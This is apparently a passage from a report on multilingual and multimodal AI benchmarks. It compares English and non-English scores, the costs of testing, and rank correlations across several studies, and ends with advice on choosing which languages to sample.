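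Most of the evidence on combinations of modality and language therefore comes from outside researchers, and it suggests the gaps are now fairly small for the strongest models. On the medical questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.9 points lower in the other seven languages than in English, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 2.5 points lower. That test has about 1,000 questions, so gaps this small are close to the limit of what it can detect. GPT-6 Astra scored about four points lower on MInfoVisQA's charts and tables when everything was in a language other than English.

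This is not a general answer, for two reasons. A small average gap can hide poor performance in one language, as it did for Kimi-K3 in Telugu on MInfoVisQA. And the large gaps in the Indian-language study come from older models tested on different languages, so comparing the two sets of results can't show how much of the improvement is due to better models and how much to easier languages.

### How well English scores predict the rest

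Single-modality and single-language benchmarks have advantages, most obviously that they take less work to build and run. The Indian-language study needed 6,860 model calls per run, where an English test would have needed 980. Running every MVL-SIB task in all 205 language varieties takes 2,050 evaluations per model. Lingua-SafetyBench discarded 45,000 of its 145,440 candidate items and corrected 18% of those it kept.

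An English-only test is also easier to control because it needs no translator, and a fault such as the extra space in "6cm" can't create a score gap between languages. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method helps may learn more from one clean English test than from noisy tests in seven languages.

English scores may also be enough to rank models. A rank correlation computed from the published scores can test this. It is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

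| Test | Scores compared | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | English and the average of seven other languages | 5 | 1.00 |
| PuMVR | Gurmukhi and Shahmukhi | 10 | 0.92 |
| Indian-language study | English and the average of six Indian languages | 8 | 0.76 |
| M5 | English and the average of the other languages | 18 | 0.59 |

On the medical questions, the five models ranked in the same order in all seven other languages as in English. But their English scores spanned 26 points, and models that far apart are easy to rank. The order could still change within one kind of question. At recognising findings, InternVL3.5-14B beat Gemma 3 12B by 4.6 points in English but lost to it by 9.8 in Arabic.

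In the Indian-language study, 22 of the 28 pairs of models ranked in the same order in both lists. Five of the six reversals were among the top four models, the ones a buyer would compare. In M5, the main exceptions were the two mBLIP models. mBLIP mT0 tied for 13th place in English but came third in the other languages. English scores therefore separate strong models from weak ones fairly well, but they understate the ability of a model whose developers focused on other languages.

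English scores are much worse at predicting how much a model's score will drop in other languages. In the Indian-language study, the best model in English had the largest drop, and Gemma, which ranked in the middle in English, had the smallest.

Scores on one multilingual image benchmark don't reliably predict scores on every other one either. Schmidt and colleagues compared results on MVL-SIB with results on other multilingual image benchmarks, for the languages they share. The scores were correlated for tests of visual inference, true-or-false statements about photographs, and multiple-choice object recognition. For tests of reading text in images, the correlation was weak or not significant. The comparison pools small and large versions of only two model families, so some of the correlation may arise because larger models do better at everything.

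Testing a sample of languages is a compromise between testing one and testing all of them. To test larger models on MVL-SIB, the team divided the languages into four tiers by resources and chose the three in each tier whose scores were closest to the tier's average. Three languages represent as many as 96 in a tier, which saves a great deal of computing and estimates the averages well. But a sample of typical languages leaves out those with the lowest scores, so benchmark designers who want to catch failures should add languages like N'Ko, where the models could only guess.
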